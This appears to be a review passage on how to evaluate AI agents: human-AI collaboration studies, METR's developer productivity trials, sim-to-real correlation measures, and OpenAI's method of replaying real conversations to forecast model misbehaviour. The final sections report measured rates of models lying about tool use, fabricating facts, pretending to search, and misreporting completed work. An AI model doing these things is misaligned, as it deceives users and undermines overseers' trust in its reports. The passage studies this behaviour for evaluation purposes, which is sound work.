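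Wang and colleagues answer three objections to research on collaboration. The first is that this research may become obsolete if AI soon writes nearly all code. They reply that people will still have to decide what to build and judge the result. The second is that studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat. They reply that researchers can develop cheaper substitutes, including simulated users. The third is that researchers should improve the agents' abilities first and leave collaboration to product designers. Wang and colleagues respond with the example of ChatGPT, which became good at conversation because its training included human preferences.

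These replies make a good case for studying collaboration, but tests of unaided work remain useful because they are precise and easy to repeat, and they match some real use. For example, a developer who hands over a bug in the evening and wants it fixed by morning mainly needs to know whether the agent can fix it alone. The second reply also depends on simulated users being good enough, which the *τ*-bench comparisons give reason to doubt.

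### A workspace that both sides can edit

In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent share a workspace, such as a text editor or a notebook for running code, and each can edit it or send messages at any time. Software alerts the agent when the workspace changes, a message arrives or nothing has happened for a while. In *τ*-bench, by contrast, the customer and the agent take turns, and only the agent can change the records.

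The pair can plan a trip, write the related work section of a research paper, or draw conclusions from tables of data. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the person and has information the agent can't see, such as a travel budget or the headings a section should have. GPT-4o can answer questions, comment, edit the workspace, wait or end the session. The pair has 30 steps to finish. In the real condition, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task, using live search tools.

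The collaborative agent first decided whether to act, message its partner or wait, and then chose the details. Shao and colleagues compared it with an autonomous agent that worked from the initial request alone. The simulated results below are for agents running on GPT-4o, the same model used with the real participants.

| | Travel plan | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: autonomous agent finished | 87% | 96% | 99% |
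| Simulated: collaborative agent finished | 74% | 97% | 89% |
| Simulated: quality of the autonomous agent's finished work (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Simulated: quality of the pair's finished work (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Real people: pair finished | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real people: preferred the pair's result to the autonomous agent's | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| Real people: satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |

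Working together improved finished work with both simulated and real users, but the simulated pairs finished less often. They often ran out of steps because the agent ignored messages or repeated itself, whereas real people made sure the task got done. If unfinished work counts as zero, the simulated pair scores slightly lower than the autonomous agent on travel (0.49 against 0.52) and data analysis (0.39 against 0.40). A developer using that score would have chosen the autonomous agent for both tasks, even though people clearly preferred the collaborative agent's results.

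The simulated people had nevertheless looked realistic. Annotators shown a real session and a simulated one correctly identified the simulated one only 57% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. The agents' errors were also similar in the two conditions. Communication problems affected 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones. However, trouble with the limits and resources of the software environment was about twice as common in real sessions (28% versus 13%), possibly because live search tools are less predictable than stored databases.

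The win rates probably overstate the benefit of collaboration, because participants compared work they had helped make with work by an agent that had never been given their preferences. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare people working with the agent to people working alone, so the study can't show whether collaboration saved time. Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work task, where people had firm views about how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step.

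Participants used their freedom to edit the workspace directly, which made up between 21% and 32% of their actions. In a separate test, professional travel planners were more satisfied when they could act at any time than when they had to take turns (3.95 against 3.55), and 70% preferred the version without turns. With only 20 participants, that preference could be due to chance.

### Do better benchmark scores make programmers faster?

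In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the link between benchmark scores and productivity with 243 people, 80% of them students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks with one of seven language models or with none. Some models completed code as people typed, while others answered questions in a chat window. No model received the task description unless the participant typed it in.

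Without a model, people took an average of 400 seconds per task. They were 78 seconds faster with GPT-3.5 and 64 seconds faster with CodeLlama-34b, but 10 seconds slower with the weaker CodeLlama-7b. Only the speedup with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

People worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and people using it were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, yet people were only 8.3% faster with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop translating into practical help beyond some point. Other explanations are possible, because the margin of error on the 8.3% figure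 runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. People were no faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, but the researchers added GPT-4o later, without randomly assigning people between it and the other models.

The type of task mattered too. People using the models spent 26.3% less time on reorganising data but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself. This is only suggestive evidence that the models were least useful on the tasks most like the benchmark.

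People's ratings of a model's helpfulness were a poor predictor of how fast they worked with it. They worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b but rated it less helpful (3.3 out of 10, against 4.2). They also accepted fewer of its code completions (5%, against 9%), although that difference could be due to chance. Participants complained that its completions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

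The models in the earlier studies are now outdated, and later projects have moved closer to everyday work. Copilot Arena collects programmers' preferences inside their normal code editors and ranks models quite differently from standard benchmarks. PULSE predicts users' satisfaction from records of their sessions with agents. Both projects measure what people like, so neither shows whether a higher-ranked agent helps people work faster.

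### Developers who felt faster but took longer

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly developers worked on real projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

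Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then effectively flipped a coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. When they did, the developer could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long they worked, including the time they spent on corrections after a colleague's review. The measure was

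$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, these figures correspond to a prediction of 46 minutes, a later estimate of 48 minutes and a measured time of about 71 minutes. Outside experts predicted savings of 38% to 39%.

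The developers' time predictions for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged what AI contributed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some said AI made the work less tiring, which could explain why they liked it, but the researchers couldn't establish whether developers were trading speed for ease.

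The study measured how people performed with 2025 tools on projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new or unfamiliar projects, where AI might help much more.

### A follow-up that many developers avoided

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and gave reasons not to trust them.

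| | First trial | Follow-up: returning developers | Follow-up: new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates point to faster work, but both intervals are consistent with no effect. The larger problem is that the trial missed some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

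Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by half on the other four, for an average saving of 26%. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%, even if the trial is perfectly run.

This probably makes the follow-up underestimate the benefit, though by how much is unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 20% speed-up under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The first trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and left out large, open-ended ones because they were hard to describe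 for the study.

After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest of those tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is. Timing the work was also difficult, because developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked.

Becker and colleagues are considering shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same set tasks. The second design would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but it would remove the familiar projects that made the first trial realistic. Another option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would be harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

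### What a real project adds

A simulated user typically has a goal and some facts to reveal. The developers in METR's study also had years of knowledge about their projects, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. They said the AI didn't use knowledge that nobody had written down. In an early check on several of these projects, agents working alone often got the main functionality right but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. A simulated user could enforce such standards only if its designer knew about them and wrote them into the prompt.

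People also form new goals as they work. In Collaborative Gym's data analysis sessions, people mainly contributed new questions for the agent to investigate. The simulated partner, like the simulated grocery shoppers, mainly had to reveal preferences it already had.

Over several weeks, the agent and the user can both learn. A developer who tells an agent to use the project's logging system shouldn't have to repeat it the following week, but Wang and colleagues note that benchmarks rarely test this. SWE-bench includes 850 tasks from one project, Django, and solving one has no effect on the next. Users also adapt in ways that an afternoon-long trial would miss. METR found no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but some participants in the follow-up had begun choosing different kinds of work to suit their agents.

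A test that ends when the code passes would count the extra code a developer writes with AI but miss any delay when colleagues review it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that developers produced 30% more code, but the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days and reviewers left 35% more comments. The firms had no statistically significant increase in completed software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another study, in which developers wrote much more code with AI but released less new software than that increase would suggest.

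### Why workplace data can mislead too

Chen and Stratton compare changes at firms that have adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that haven't yet. This removes trends that affect all firms, but firms choose when to adopt. If a firm buys AI tools just as it starts an ambitious new product, the product might account for some of the extra code and the slower reviews. Review times are in calendar days rather than hours of work, so they don't show how much effort reviewers spent.

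Counts of output can also mislead, because an agent can write 200 lines where 50 would do, and a developer can split one change into three. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they were allowed to use AI for it. Firms' records are much larger and cover more kinds of work, but nobody defined the tasks in advance.

Surveys cost less to run, but their results depend on what respondents think they are estimating. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both claims can be true, since a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but never have built it without AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from representative. METR's staff, who knew about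 the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value.

The gap between individual and company-wide estimates can be even larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called this very weak evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The whole company may not speed up as much as each person does, because people may still have to wait for computing power or for each other. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

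## Correcting simulated scores with a small number of real tests

METR paid experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks in its first trial, while a simulator can run thousands of tasks overnight. A few real tests can show whether a simulator ranks agents correctly and can correct the score it gives a single agent. Much of this method comes from robotics, where someone usually has to reset the scene after every real attempt.

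### Measuring whether a simulator ranks agents correctly

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether programs that steer a robot well in an early version of the Habitat simulator also steer a real robot well. They scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles and ran nine navigation programs in both the room and the scanned copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

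They measured predictive fidelity with the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. If program $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

An $r$ of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Adding the same amount to every simulated score leaves $r$ unchanged.

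With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost every program reached its goal nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. Turning off sliding in the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844.

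Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It penalises a simulator that ranks every agent correctly if the scores don't lie on a straight line. It can also change drastically because of small errors when the agents are about equally good. Their alternative, *Mean Maximum Rank Violation* (MMRV), measures how much a wrong ranking would cost. For each pair of agents,

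$$V(i,j) = \begin{cases} |y_i - y_j| & \text{if simulation and reality order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the $K$ agents and averages them:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_j V(i,j).$$

Four of Kadian and colleagues' programs show how the two measures work. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a program reaches the goal and takes a short path.

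| Program | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with the real scores | – | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| MMRV | – | 0.08 | 0 |

With sliding, B falls from second place to last, so it is wrongly ranked below C, which is only 0.01 worse in reality, and D, which is 0.15 worse. The worst violations for A, B, C and D are therefore 0, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.15, which average 0.08. Without sliding, the order is correct and MMRV is 0. The correlation is still below 1, mainly because the simulator now underrates C by 0.14.

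### How far a high correlation can be trusted

Kadian and colleagues chose the best simulator settings using the same nine programs and room they used to measure the improvement. Testing those settings on a tenth program or in another room would have been stricter.

The mix of agents also affects how closely simulated and real scores appear to match. Li and colleagues tested their simulator, SIMPLER, with six robot-control programs on tasks such as picking up a can, and found an average correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. But three of the six were the same program at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, which are easy to tell apart. More impressively, SIMPLER predicted that one program would be unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. When the researchers then wrapped a real arm in gift paper, that program's performance fell more than that of the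 program they compared it with.

SIMPLER's scores for individual agents could also be very inaccurate. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that one program did very badly at putting a toy aubergine in a simulated sink but often succeeded with the real robot.

Robotics researchers now routinely report these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses both correlation and MMRV, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four programs on three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and results from 752 real pick-up tasks, though its estimates for opening and closing things are less certain. A simulator usually has to resemble the real test to predict its results well. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, while simulations of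 the actual test conditions reached 0.895.

Studies with people have rarely tested enough agents to use either measure. The ranking claim for simulated housework rests on two robots, and the correlation for two robots is always 1 or −1 unless they tie, so it would not be informative. The *τ*-bench study tested only one agent with people, so neither measure can be calculated.

### Correcting the score of one agent

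*Prediction-powered inference* estimates an agent's real score from many simulated tests and a small paired sample, in which the agent does the same tasks with simulated users and with real people. Let $f$ be a simulated result and $y$ a real one, with $N$ simulated tasks and $n$ paired ones. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated results.

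Suppose an assistant succeeds on 78% of 5,000 simulated tasks. On another 100 tasks, it succeeds 77% of the time with simulated users and 64% with people. The corrected estimate is 78 + (64 − 77) = 65%. This is one point higher than the result with people because, with simulated users, the assistant scored one point lower on the 100 tasks than on the 5,000.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, but the estimate is still uncertain because it depends on only 100 pairs. Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and $\rho$ the correlation between them from task to task. The variance of the estimate is

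$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

For a pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.477 when $p$ is 65% and 0.414 when $p$ is 78%. Without a simulator, 100 real tests at a 65% success rate would give a margin of error of about 9.3 points.

| Task-by-task correlation | The 100 paired tests are worth | Margin of error |
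|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 57 unpaired real tests | ±12.4 points |
| 0.3 | about 80 | ±10.4 |
| 0.5 | about 110 | ±8.9 |
| 0.7 | about 180 | ±7.0 |

If the correlation is below about 0.44, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator and average the 100 real results. At 0.5, the 5,000 simulated tasks help about as much as ten more real tests. A correlation of 0.7 is close to the maximum here, which is about 0.73 because the agent succeeds more often with simulated users than with real ones, so some results must differ.

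At a correlation of 0.5, the agent would succeed with both users on about 59 of the 100 paired tasks, only with the simulated user on 18, only with the person on 5, and with neither on 18. At a correlation of zero, these numbers would be about 49, 28, 15 and 8. In both cases the agent's average success rate is 77% with the simulated user and 64% with the person, so the two cases can only be distinguished by comparing results on individual tasks.

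A simulator that gets the average right but can't predict results on individual tasks therefore does little to reduce the number of real tests needed. If simulated and real success were both 64% but unrelated from one task to the next, the 100 pairs would give an estimate only about as precise as 50 ordinary real tests would. The developer would also need the real tests to learn that the simulated average was right.

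The developer can reduce this problem by giving the simulated results less weight, a technique called a *control variate*. With the ideal weight, the 100 pairs at a correlation of 0.5 would give an estimate about as precise as 130 real tests would. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the same small sample.

### A test with a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made digital copies of these objects and ran simulated tests with hundreds of other objects.

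For one control program, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. These savings don't match the table exactly because the robot could earn partial credit and the researchers used a more conservative margin of error that is valid even for small samples. In a related check, the margins from a control variate became less reliable as the researchers added simulations.

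When the researchers left out the hardest of four starting positions for the second program, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. Simulated scores separated the hard position from the easy ones, but they didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A simulator that helps with a varied set of tasks can therefore be useless for a uniform one.

Badithela and colleagues also found that repeated real attempts from the same position could end differently. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged many simulated attempts for each real one. Developers could do the same with simulated users, but the result of each real test would still depend partly on the person.

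The method has other requirements:

- **Random pairs.** The developer has to choose the paired tasks at random from the full set. If the developer picks easy ones for the human test, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The people should also represent the intended users, since a correction measured with students applies to students.
- **Untested tasks.** Zhou and colleagues collected suitable pairs for *τ*-bench, but people did all 165 tasks, so the corrected score for those tasks is exactly the score with people, and simulation adds nothing.
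- **New pairs for each agent.** A simulator may overrate one agent and underrate another, as SIMPLER did with the aubergine, so a correction measured on last year's assistant may not fit this year's.

High correlation across agents doesn't guarantee high correlation across tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that recent robot simulators have been shown to agree with real tests only for the programs and measures tested, and can't reliably predict the outcome of a single attempt.

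### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Companies with a chatbot already in use have another source of real data. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers use past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave:

1. They pick messages at random from people's recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
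2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and another program looks for new kinds.
4. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The user messages in a replay come from real people, so no simulated user is needed. Replays also give the new model few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional test sessions.

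The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. They revised these forecasts after release but before seeing the real rates. Four of them show how much the accuracy varied:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
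| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

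Across three releases, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7 of the 13. When smaller changes are included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the replay. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed most, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change.

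Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so the correlation is high partly because the method can tell common behaviours from rare ones.

To find the causes of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the people had changed, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software or chance. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

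Agents that use tools are harder to replay because files and websites change, and an untested model with access to live systems could do damage. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools in sessions recorded by OpenAI staff. When this model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge mistook the replay for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without these resources, it did so 11.6% of the time.

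### When the new answer would have changed the conversation

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to move her flight to Friday. The old assistant changes the flight without mentioning a $75 fee, and she writes, "Thanks, please add a bag too." In the replay, the new assistant tells her about the fee and asks whether to go ahead, so her recorded message no longer makes sense as a reply. She might have agreed, complained or kept her original flight, but we can't tell which from the records.

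The replay therefore stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more of the conversation didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. That is plausible for hateful content or a false claim, which a grader can often spot in a single reply. It is less likely to be true for measuring whether an assistant helps someone reach a goal. A clarifying question delays the work by one message and helps only after the person answers, so a single-reply test includes the delay but not the benefit.

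A related problem is that the old model helped shape the earlier part of each conversation. If it often misunderstood people, the new model will mostly have to recover from misunderstandings that it might have avoided. People who gave up early are underrepresented here too, and a more capable model may attract requests that nobody made to the old one.

To continue the conversation after the changed reply, developers need either a simulated user, which introduces errors, or a trial with real people. A small trial could supply the paired results for prediction-powered inference, provided the simulated users predict individual outcomes well enough.

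### What consent and privacy rule out

OpenAI's main study used only conversations from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information automatically and published only overall rates. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, the coding agent Codex and other companies' software built on OpenAI's models. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts may therefore not apply to a law firm's AI assistant that reads confidential contracts.

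Outside researchers can't check the results on the same data because a company can't simply hand over its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The correlation with real rates was 0.65. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, while forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data were off by 1.75.

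The public data worked much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that matter most when a model acts for someone, such as lying about tools or misreporting what work it has finished. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and few resembled a long task in which an assistant uses tools and reports back.
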